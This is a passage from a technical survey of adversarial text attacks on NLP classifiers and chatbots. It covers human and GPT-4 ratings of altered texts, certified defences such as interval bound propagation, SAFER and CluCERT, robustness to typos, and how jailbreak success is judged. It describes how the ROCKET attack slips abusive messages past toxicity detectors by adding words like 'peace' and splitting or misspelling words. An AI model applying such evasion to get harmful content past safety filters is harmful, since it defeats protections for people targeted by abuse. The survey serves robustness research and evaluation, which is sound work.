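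Readers suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. If half the texts were altered, they would be right 69.5% of the time, nearly the same as the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler alone. Readers who suspected a text identified 45% of the altered words, and those who knew how many words had been altered identified 52%. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found least clear and 25.5% of those they found clearest.

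Tonni and colleagues got a much milder result. Crowd workers rated about 3,000 short film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the review) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). One in five reviews was unaltered, and the rest came from TextFooler, BAE, the genetic attack and an attack that adds typos.

| Text | Mean score | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
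| Originals | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Typing errors | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All altered texts | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

As Tonni and colleagues suggest, counting every score of 2 or more as suspicion brings their result for altered texts close to Dyrmishi and colleagues' 60%. But it also makes 61% of the originals suspicious, compared with 21% in the earlier study, and no cut-off brings both figures into line.

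The choice of texts may explain part of the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their examples evenly over the share of words changed, up to 40%, so heavily altered texts were probably more common than in an attack's normal output, and readers were more suspicious of those. FGA never changes more than 20% of the words, which may partly explain why it had the lowest suspicion rate. The studies also rank BAE differently against TextFooler, and Tonni and colleagues say they don't know why. Readers also often disagree about how suspicious a text is. Of 315 reviews that three workers rated, only 43 got the same score from all three.

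Tonni and colleagues found almost no correlation between how suspicious readers found a text and any of the automatic measures they tried, including similarity scores such as BERTScore and BLEU. They then trained a model to predict suspicion, and its predictions correlated moderately with the human ratings (0.515). When they added this model to TextFooler as a constraint, a majority of workers thought the new version's text more human than ordinary TextFooler's in 18 of 23 pairs of reviews. The test was small and used only texts for which the constraint could lower the predicted suspicion.

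### Language models in place of readers

Human readers are slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to score, from 1 to 5, how well each altered text kept its meaning, with the changed words marked. The table compares success rates after removing the texts that human judges or GPT-4 rejected.

| Attack | Reported success | After human judges | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
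| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

The GPT-4 and human totals are close, with GPT-4 sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient. Agreement on individual texts is harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4 and human scores were within one point of each other 99% of the time, but that is a generous test on a five-point scale, because a judge who always answered 2 would be within one point of every human score from 1 to 3.

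They then trained a small language model on about 12,000 of GPT-4's judgments, so that an attack can use it during the search with little computation. As with any other filter, the threshold matters. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on news stories fell from 93.3% before filtering to 23.3% with a minimum score of 2 and 5.9% with a minimum of 3.

GPT-4 is a poorer substitute for human readers when judging how suspicious a text seems. When Tonni and colleagues used it to score suspicion, the results suggested it was better at detecting altered texts than at predicting which ones would make a person suspicious. A model that detects every swap is useful as a defence, but its output doesn't show which swaps a reader would accept.

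### Counting only the successes that readers accept

Let s be the attack success rate and v the share of successful texts that readers accept. The adjusted success rate is

s × v,

with the same denominator as before, the inputs that the model first classified correctly. Zhou and colleagues use the same definition. In Hauser and colleagues' tests, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 90.47% of Yelp reviews. The result depends almost entirely on what "accept" means:

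| What readers must accept | v | Adjusted success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90.5% |
| The label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 85.9% | 77.7% |
| The meaning of the whole text (Zhou and colleagues) | 18% | 16.3% |
| Every single swap (Hauser and colleagues' estimate) | 4% | 3.6% |

The calculation assumes that v carries over from one study to another, although the victim models, the reviews and the readers differ. It also blames the attack for every label that readers got "wrong", when they disagreed with the dataset on some originals too. A rough correction is possible with two labels. Let e be the readers' error rate on originals, a their agreement with the dataset on altered texts, and f the share of altered texts whose true label has flipped. If readers make errors at the same rate on both kinds of text, then

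a = (1 − f)(1 − e) + fe, so f = (1 − e − a) / (1 − 2e).

With e = 0.112, TextFooler flips the true label of about 4% of its texts, and BAE flips the label of 43%. TextFooler's success rate, adjusted for label changes, rises to about 87%. BAE's success rate on the same Yelp reviews falls from 31.5% to about 18%.

The adjustment can understate how vulnerable the model is because, like any filter applied after the search, it only removes successes.

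### Which conditions a real attacker has to meet

All these adjustments make sense only if attackers care what readers think. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that many don't. Someone sending an insult needs the filter to pass it and the victim to understand it, but it doesn't matter if the victim notices the odd spelling. *From Hero to Zéroe* had made a similar point in 2020, calling synonym swaps and paraphrases implausible for spam and social media posts.

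Chen and colleagues consider an attacker's main goals to be fooling the detector, keeping the harmful message and using few queries. Small changes, fluency and grammar are secondary. Their attack, ROCKET, uses tricks that require no expertise and needs access only to the detector's decisions. It adds harmless words such as "peace" to the message, then splits or misspells words, as in "foo lish" for "foolish", until the detector lets the message through.

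On a collection of offensive tweets, with every attack given only the classifier's predicted label, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries, TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78, and DeepWordBug at its stronger setting succeeded 85.4% of the time. Readers then scored whether the harmful message had survived, up to a maximum of 2. On toxic messages, ROCKET scored 1.98, DeepWordBug 1.03, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. If each success rate is multiplied by the share of the maximum score the attack received, ROCKET moves ahead of DeepWordBug, with about 72% against 44%.

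DeepWordBug's low score is a warning that a sentence's meaning may not survive misspelling. *Perturbations in the Wild* notes that people who design spelling attacks generally assume it will and don't check. The assumption held for fake reviews, where DeepWordBug scored a perfect 2.00. But an insult can depend on one word, and enough random letters will make that word unreadable.

The argument fits abuse better than spam. On the two spam collections, no attack, including ROCKET, succeeded more than 6.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally. Tonni and colleagues add fake reviews, which need to look human-written, and phishing emails, whose recipients have often been taught to look for clumsy writing. Later work hasn't always followed the new ranking. For example, *Q-FAKER* (2025) attacks classifiers for the same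 security tasks but judges the quality of its texts by encoder similarity, perplexity and grammar errors.

| Attacker | What has to survive | Does it matter if readers notice the changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posting abuse | The insult | Hardly |
| Spammer | The offer and a way to respond | Somewhat |
| Phisher | The request and the supposed sender | Yes |
| Seller of fake reviews | The praise or criticism | Yes |
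| Spreader of fake news | The false claim | Yes |
| Researcher testing a classifier | The correct label | Only if the test is about unnoticed changes |

A seller of fake reviews can ignore most of the lost meaning that Hauser and colleagues measured, but the reviews must still convey the right sentiment without making readers suspicious. Of the texts altered by TextFooler, 85.9% conveyed the right sentiment and 38.5% raised no suspicion. Multiplying these percentages would assume that the two results are independent, but a garbled text probably fails both tests. Without that assumption, between 24.4% and 38.5% of texts pass both, which reduces the 90.5% success rate on Yelp reviews to between 22% and 35%. Readers also suspected one in five unaltered reviews, so even a perfect attack would score below 100% by this measure.

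## Mathematical guarantees against word substitution

When an attack fails, a successful substitution may still exist. A guarantee, or certificate, rules this out for a single text by proving that no combination of substitutes, drawn from a fixed list for each word, changes the model's prediction. The proof must cover every combination without trying each one, because there can be too many to test. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), the median long film review has about 10^31 allowed versions.

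Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. For the same model, inputs and allowed substitutes,

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy against the best allowed attack ≤ accuracy under a tested attack.

A classifier's true robustness is usually impossible to compute, but it lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack is too high if the attack missed a successful substitution, and certified accuracy is too low if the proof method fails on texts that are actually safe. If the two are far apart, it is unclear which is inaccurate. Jia and colleagues trained one film-review classifier on extra, randomly altered reviews. It kept 35.2% accuracy under a genetic attack, but they could certify only 0.3%, so its true robustness could be almost anywhere in between.

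### A linear example

The simplest case is a linear bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and adds up one weight per word. In an invented example, the classifier labels a review positive if its total is above zero, and "A charming film with a clever script" scores 1.2, so its margin, or distance from zero, is 1.2. The table gives the most damaging allowed substitute for each word.

| Word | Worst substitute | Fall in score |
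|---|---|---|
| charming | quaint | 0.3 |
| clever | crafty | 0.5 |
| film | flick | 0.2 |
| script | screenplay | 0.1 |

Together these swaps lower the score by 1.1, to 0.1, which is still positive. No other combination can lower it further, so the prediction is safe. If "flick" lowered the score by 0.4 instead of 0.2, the total fall would be 1.3 and the score would end at −0.1, making "A quaint flick with a crafty screenplay" a successful attack. Allowing at most two changed words would make the prediction safe again, since the two largest falls add up to 0.9.

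With eight substitutes for each of the four words, there are 6,561 versions of the review, but the proof requires checking only 32 substitutes. It is also exact, meaning that an attack exists whenever the proof fails. Both advantages depend on each word contributing separately to the score. In a neural network, the effect of "crafty" may depend on whether "film" has become "flick", so combining the worst swap for each word doesn't necessarily give the worst score for the whole review.

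### Interval bound propagation

Jia and colleagues instead calculate a range that must contain the network's output for every allowed version. The method, interval bound propagation, works through the network one layer at a time:

1. For each number in a word's embedding, find the smallest value l and the largest value u among the word and its substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the allowed embeddings.
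2. Where a layer computes a weighted sum, get the largest possible result by using u for inputs with positive weights and l for inputs with negative weights. Do the reverse for the smallest result.
3. Where a layer applies a function that only ever rises, apply it to both ends of the range. Where it multiplies two numbers, as an LSTM does, multiply the ends in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest products.
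4. With two labels, certify the text if the whole range of the final score is on the correct side of zero.

The ranges are often too wide because the method doesn't track which values occur together. Suppose a word's embedding is (1, 0), its only substitute's is (0, 1), and the score is the sum of the two numbers minus 0.5. Either word gives a score of 0.5, so the prediction can't change. But the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which aren't words, so the calculated range runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and the method fails to certify the prediction.

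Each layer then starts from ranges that are already too wide. Jia and colleagues suggest that this may be why their LSTM, whose calculation passes through all the words in turn, did worse than a CNN, which processes a few neighbouring words at a time. The ranges also grow exponentially with the number of layers, which is why *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT.

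Jia and colleagues' remedy is to train the network so that the ranges stay narrow. They minimize

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss,

where the upper bound comes from the intervals and κ sets how much it counts. They also add a layer that learns to rearrange the word embeddings so that they fit more tightly into boxes. Without it, they could not certify more than 52.2% of the reviews they used for development. The table shows the final results for the CNN on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

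| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the last model, the true robustness on these reviews is known to within 0.8 points. Training it this way lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% and made each pass through the training data take two to four times as long. But certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

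A certificate also needs a fixed list of substitutes. In the original genetic attack, each swap could change which other swaps were allowed. Jia and colleagues therefore based the list on the unaltered review, with up to eight neighbours per word, and used a language model to remove unlikely ones. They also allowed each word to change only once.

They also considered a much simpler guarantee, giving a word and all its neighbours the same embedding so that swapping them can't change the model's output. But those neighbours have their own neighbours, and following these links would merge 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

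### Randomised smoothing over synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses randomised smoothing, which does not require access to the network's internals. The method makes many copies of the text, replaces each word in each copy with a random word from a set of related words, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

Suppose an attacker swaps one word for a synonym, and each of the two words has 100 possible replacements. If they share 95 of those replacements, then 95% of the random copies are equally likely whichever word the text contains, so the swap can change each label's share of the vote by at most 5 percentage points.

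For several swaps, let q_i be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its allowed synonyms, as a fraction of the set. Each label's share can change by at most

D = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_R,

where R is the number of words the attacker may change, and the product uses the R words with the smallest overlaps. The correct label might lose D while the runner-up gains D, so the prediction is safe if the correct label leads by more than 2D.

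If the vote is 90% to 10%, the lead is 0.8. With four changeable words and an overlap of 0.95 for each, 2D is about 0.37 and the text is certified. With ten such words, 2D is about 0.803, and the certificate just fails. A 200-word review can still be certified because many words don't count against the certificate. SAFER builds each set by following chains of synonyms, up to 100 words. If a chain ends before that, all its words share the same set, and swapping one for another changes nothing.

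The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every copy outside the overlap votes for the wrong label. Ye and colleagues prove that this worst case holds for some classifier, so a tighter bound needs more information about the model than the vote shares.

The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can run every random copy. Ye and colleagues sample 5,000 copies of each text and require the measured lead to exceed 2D by a margin for sampling error, which is about 0.046 with two labels. The chance of certifying a text whose true lead does not exceed 2D is then at most 1%. That limit applies to each text separately, so a large test set could include a few false certificates.

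On IMDB, with all words open to change, SAFER's certified accuracy was 81.16% for a CNN and 87.35% for BERT, compared with 79.74% for interval bounds with a CNN. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, SAFER reached only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval bounds. These certificates apply to the vote, not to a single run of the underlying BERT model, so a developer who wants the protection has to run the model multiple times.

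The size of the replacement sets matters a great deal. For the CNN on IMDB, Ye and colleagues found:

| Largest set | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Small sets overlap too little to certify many texts. Very large sets overlap well, but drawing from them replaces so many words with loosely related ones that the text given to the classifier loses the review's meaning.

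Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp for its own method, and near 70% on IMDB for the next-best method. SAFER, one of the other methods compared, therefore scored no higher than that on IMDB, but it had reached 87.35% in Ye and colleagues' own tests, so the conditions must have differed.

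### S-GBT and the meaning of "certified"

Another approach limits how strongly a network's output can respond to its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate M_j, a limit on how steeply an output can change with input number j. If substitutions change that number by at most δ_j, the output changes by at most

Σ M_j δ_j.

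Training then penalizes large values of M_j. One pass through IMDB with a bidirectional LSTM takes 25 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds when training with interval bounds.

*S-GBT*, from June 2026, extends the method to curvature, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. With T_jk as a limit on the second derivatives, its bound is

Σ M_j δ_j + ½ Σ T_jk δ_j δ_k.

The new term can't be negative, so this bound is never tighter than the earlier one, although the paper describes the result as tighter certified robustness. The new term could help only if the first term used the actual slope at the original text instead of the worst slope anywhere. Penalizing curvature might still help as a training method.

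The experiments don't settle that question. The paper reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics, with up to eight substitutes per word. This figure is the accuracy under the particle swarm attack, not a proven minimum. Bouri and Saoud use the term the same way for their 84.3% on IMDB.

*S-GBT* also reports 90.7% accuracy under attack, 23.4 points above the earlier method's 67.3%. But the 90.7% excludes inputs the model misclassified before any attack, while the 67.3% appears to cover all inputs. If so, the newer method did worse, since its clean accuracy of 63.3% implies that its accuracy under attack on all inputs would be about 57%.

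### Insertions, deletions and large language models

Most certificates against synonym swaps don't cover added or removed words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers both by smoothing with deletions. It classifies many copies of the text, each with random words removed, and takes a vote over the results. Two texts that differ by a few edits often become identical once the edited words are removed, so their votes must be similar. The certificate gives a radius, the number of words an attacker can insert, delete or replace without changing the prediction.

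Long texts remain readable with a larger share of their words missing, so AdaptDel deletes more from them. Huang and colleagues tested it on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with film and business reviews, spam and unreliable news. Compared with earlier methods, its average radius was more than 50% larger and its clean accuracy was at most two points lower.

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so in principle it also works for large language models that outsiders can't inspect. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The method uses a language model to pick the most important words in the input and discards the rest. It then makes 1,000 versions of the shortened text by hiding random words and filling the gaps with synonyms. It discards versions whose encodings fall outside the largest group and takes a vote among the answers for those that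 remain.

The argument again depends on overlap. If each version keeps three words out of ten and the attacker changes one word, that word is hidden in 70% of versions, so at most 30% of the votes can change. Wang and colleagues report an average radius of 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news stories and 1.16 on mathematics problems.

These figures are weaker than a proof for GPT-3.5 on the original text, for three reasons. The radius applies to the shortened text, and an edit to the full text could change which words are kept. The calculation multiplies the possible change in votes by a stability factor, which Wang and colleagues estimate by assuming two events are independent. The proof also requires two texts to become identical when their differences are hidden, but the method fills each gap with synonyms of the hidden word, so a changed word can still affect the result.

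In a separate test on Vicuna, a small open model, TextBugger still succeeded on 41.3% of short film reviews protected by this method. Smoothing can therefore be applied to language models, but CluCERT's certificates are approximate and cover only a few words.

| Method | Model and data | Allowed changes | Certified result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | CNN, IMDB | Up to 8 neighbours per word, any number of words | 74.2% accuracy | Training 2–4 times slower |
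| SAFER | BERT, IMDB | Synonyms with word cosine of at least 0.8, any number of words | 87.35% accuracy | 5,000 runs per text |
| S-GBT | CNN, Yahoo! Answers | Up to 8 neighbours per word | None; 90.7% is accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy 9 points lower than with ordinary training |
| AdaptDel | RoBERTa, four datasets | Any words inserted, deleted or replaced, up to the radius | Average radius over 50% larger than before | 5,000 runs per text |
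| CluCERT | GPT-3.5, short film reviews | Any words replaced, up to the radius | Average radius 1.58 words (approximate) | 1,000 runs per text |

### Substitutes outside the list

A synonym certificate gives no protection against a word that isn't on its list. Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences are built on the assumption that the attacker's synonyms are known, when an attacker can use others. In their comparison, BERT defended with SAFER kept only 9.5% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler's default settings, compared with 10.3% for undefended BERT. This doesn't contradict SAFER's certified accuracy of 87.35%, because TextFooler allows much looser substitutes than SAFER's list does. The version of SAFER they tested may also have differed from the certified one.

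A longer list of substitutes protects against more attacks, but it also makes texts harder to certify and brings in more words that aren't synonyms, as Chiang and Lee found for embedding neighbours. The guarantee requires the label to stay the same for every listed word, even one that changes the meaning. If "bad" were on the list for "good", a review could be certified only if the classifier gave both versions the same label, and one of those labels would be wrong.

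Certificates that allow any word to change, not just swaps from a list of allowed substitutions, can also guarantee the same label after the meaning has changed. With a radius of one word, AdaptDel guarantees that inserting "not" into "This is a good film" leaves the label positive. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a rough proxy for whether the meaning is preserved.

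Paraphrases are even harder to certify against, because a rewrite can change nearly every word and keep the meaning, which puts it far outside a radius of two or three words. Certifying a model against paraphrases in general would first require a definition of acceptable paraphrases that is precise enough for a proof, which a list of synonyms can't provide.

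## Measuring attack success on chatbots

A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so a program can check whether an attack succeeded by comparing the predicted label with the correct one. A chatbot writes free text, and a request such as "Plan a weekend in Lisbon" has no single correct answer. The same chatbot may also answer it differently on two runs, so a different answer isn't necessarily the result of an attack. A person or a program has to read the answer and decide whether the attack succeeded. Partly for this reason, Tamber and colleagues chose to study models that score texts. A search model has clearly failed if it ranks an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, whereas free text can go wrong in an unlimited number of ways.

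The OECD catalogue uses the same formula to measure attack success on chatbots as on image classifiers, successful attacks divided by attempts. Success is harder to define, because it can mean a changed answer, a less accurate one, a misunderstood command or a harmful answer, depending on the test.

### A changed answer

TextAttack has three goal functions for models that output text, two of them described in terms of translation:

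| Goal function | What the attack tries to achieve |
|---|---|
| MinimizeBleu | Lower the BLEU overlap with a reference translation, by default to zero |
| NonOverlappingOutput | Leave no word the same as the word at that position in the comparison text |
| MaximizeLevenshtein | Raise the edit distance between the output and a reference translation |

A program can compute all three measures without understanding the text, so they can misjudge how much the meaning has changed. Suppose the expected answer is "Paris is the capital of France" and the chatbot writes "Yes, Paris is the capital of France". The extra word shifts all the others by one place, so no position matches and the attack counts as a success, although the meaning is the same. If "Take 5 mg a day with food" becomes "Take 50 mg a day with food", six of the seven words still match, the BLEU score is about 0.64 and the edit distance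 is 1. The change is small by all three measures, but the new answer could hurt someone.

Anyone who uses these goals on a chatbot should first run the unaltered prompt several times. If the answers already differ enough to meet the goal, the success rate measures the chatbot's ordinary variation as well as the attack.

### A fall in accuracy

When the questions have known answers, a researcher can instead measure how much worse the model does after a change to the prompt. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, split the input into an instruction P, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative", and a sample x, such as the review. They altered only the instruction, so one edit could affect every sample in a dataset. Their measure is the performance drop rate:

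PDR = 1 − Σ M[f(A(P), x), y] / Σ M[f(P, x), y].

Here f is the model, A(P) is the altered instruction, y is the correct answer and M is the score for one answer. For classification, M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For translation, it is the BLEU score. Falls in accuracy from 90% to 60% and from 30% to 20% both give a drop rate of 33%.

In the attacks on sentiment classifiers, accuracy under attack was A(1 − s), so the drop rate would equal the success rate s. The two differ here because an altered instruction also applies to samples the model had got wrong, and can correct some of them. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a new instruction breaks 15 of those answers but repairs 10 others. Accuracy falls to 75% and the drop rate is 6.25%, although 18.75% of the correct answers became wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports many changes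 in both directions when researchers reword a question, so the drop rate can hide how many answers change.

*PromptRobust* used several attacks familiar from sentiment classifiers on 13 datasets. The average drop rate was 31% for TextFooler, 33% for BERT-Attack, and 21% and 17% for the two spelling attacks. It was 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is weak evidence of robustness. Attacking GPT-4 directly cost too much, so the researchers gave it instructions optimized against ChatGPT, and they found that such instructions rarely work well as attacks on a second model. They attacked only the three best of ten instructions of each type. Some of those probably scored best by luck, so even a harmless rewording would tend to lower their scores.

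The way answers are scored can also lower measured accuracy. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 differently worded instructions. One set of multiple-choice science questions is usually scored by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options. Scored this way, Google's Gemma 2 ranged in accuracy from 25% to 90% depending on the instruction, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model instead compared the written answers with the correct one, the standard deviation was half a point.

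Human annotators then checked answers to 300 questions from six datasets. The verdict was the same under all 12 instructions for 73% of the questions, but it changed at least once for 48% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that wording has little effect on correctness. However, average accuracy can stay steady because the changes cancel out, and whether someone who asks a question once gets a correct answer can still depend on the wording.

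### A misunderstood command

An assistant that sets alarms or plays music has to work out which action the user wants, called the intent. For "Wake me at seven", the intent is "set alarm". Because each request has a correct label, the ordinary attack success rate can be used. But this rate doesn't count every error, since an assistant that sets the alarm for eleven has still identified the intent correctly.

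*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on 500 commands. Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean commands, typing errors did the most damage. Putting the commands in lower case had no measurable effect, and swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean commands (71.8%) but lost nearly nine times as many points to typing errors as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 1.3. On 500 commands, 1.3 points is a net loss of only six or seven answers. The test also used only one random set of errors, so the factor of nine could easily change in a second run.

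### Typos and rewording in ordinary prompts

Most people who mistype a prompt aren't attacking anything. Tests of such accidents make random changes and don't search for the most damaging one.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The word-level changes included typos, split or merged words, extra spaces and deleted stopwords. Padding put characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt. Added context included personas and emotional phrases. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the models lost.

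| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is for the worst change in its group, so a typical change lowers the score less. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. The changed questions still seem answerable, since a judge model, with three human experts checking the riskiest kinds of change, found that 99.8% of the sampled prompts kept all the information needed for the answer.

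Paraphrases written by a language model did little harm to most models. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be because language models tend to rewrite questions in standard wording that other models handle well, so the result may not hold for paraphrases written by people.

They also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let q be the share of versions of a question that the model answers correctly. The total variance of its right and wrong answers is then

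Var(q) + average of q(1 − q).

The first term reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and the second reflects how often the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the last 10 right in half of the versions. The total variance is 0.1275 and the second term is 0.025, so wording accounts for about 20%. Wording's share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so these shares also include any random variation between runs.

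A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased test questions for 34 models and found that their ranking stayed largely the same. The two results are compatible because the 63% includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, and the changes that disturbed the ranking most were padding with quotation marks and blank lines.

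Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four datasets. They gave 10% of the words one typing error each, by either hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent letters.

| GPT-5.4 | No errors | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

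Reasoning seems to have made the damage worse. With 400 questions, each figure has a margin of about 3 to 4 points, so the difference suggests this but doesn't establish it. In *Brittlebench*, however, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced the average loss from word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. It is therefore still unclear whether reasoning protects a model from typos. Both companies have since released newer models.

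The largest loss from swapped letters was on school mathematics problems, where GPT-5.4 with reasoning fell from 96% to 73%. Some of that loss probably occurred because swaps changed the numbers in the problems. In the same paper's tests on four small open models, swaps turned 77% of correct answers wrong when they affected a number and 33% when they didn't. If a swap turns "48 apples" into "84 apples", the correct answer changes too, and a model that solves the new problem is marked wrong. The test is then invalid for the same reason as one that replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review but keeps the original label.

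Changed numbers can't explain all the damage, since a third of the originally correct answers went wrong even when the numbers stayed the same. Typing errors also do much more harm in some sentences than in others. When Zhu and colleagues put them into the sentences needed to solve a problem, the four small models' scores fell by 21.0 points. The same amount of damage to an irrelevant sentence lowered scores by 2.5 points, and inserting fillers such as "um" into ordinary questions had almost no effect.

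### A harmful answer

In safety tests, an attack succeeds if the chatbot gives a harmful answer to a request it should refuse. Evaluators have several ways to decide whether an attack succeeded.

One way to measure attack success is to have a program search the chatbot's answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" and count a success if it finds none. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it wrongly counts a nonsense answer as a success and an answer that apologizes and then complies as a failure.

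**Fixed rubrics.** Written rules state what counts, for example that the answer must contain usable steps. People or models can apply them.

A judge model is a language model that reads the request and the chatbot's answer and returns a verdict or a score. Some judges are classifiers trained on harmful text, and others are general chatbots given instructions, which may include a rubric.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing chatbots for harmful behaviour. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

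They then ran eight evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models under attack. One of the researchers had labelled every answer by hand and found 48 successes. The table shows four of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Successes caught, of 48 | Other answers wrongly flagged, of 992 | Reported success rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's safety classifier) | 45 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.79 |
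| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.21 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Percentage agreement is misleading when successes are rare. An evaluator that called every attack a failure would agree with the human on 95.4% of these answers but have a kappa of 0. The best of the eight evaluators, with a kappa of 0.81, was a GPT-4o judge that was given written criteria and answered yes or no. The first three kappas in the table follow from the counts, and Wan and colleagues report the fourth.

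The success rate is 4.6% according to the human labels, and OpenAI Moderation gives a closer estimate than searching for refusal phrases does. But only 13 of the 58 answers it flagged were real successes. Its estimate is close because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. Many of the misses were answers to requests for misinformation, a category it doesn't have, and many of the false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

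The success rate also depends on the minimum score counted as a success. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

A clear rubric can produce much better agreement. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models follow the norms of honest research. Its two judge models gave the same verdict on 96.3% of about 20,500 answers, with a kappa of 0.94. Three people applied the same rubric to about 1,000 answers, and their pairwise kappas were between 0.85 and 0.89. Agreement was lowest on prompts whose purpose was disguised.

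On other questions, people disagree with each other too. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measures whether a chatbot gives up its position under challenge. On 30 answers that two people both labelled, their kappa was 0.40, slightly below the 0.41 to 0.47 between the people and the judge model. Thirty answers is a very small sample, but the result suggests that low agreement with humans doesn't always mean a bad judge. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge model can also give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a test of whether rewording its instructions changes the verdict has to separate that noise from the effect of the wording.

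### How judge errors change the rate

Let α be the true success rate. If the judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the other answers, the expected reported rate is

R = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

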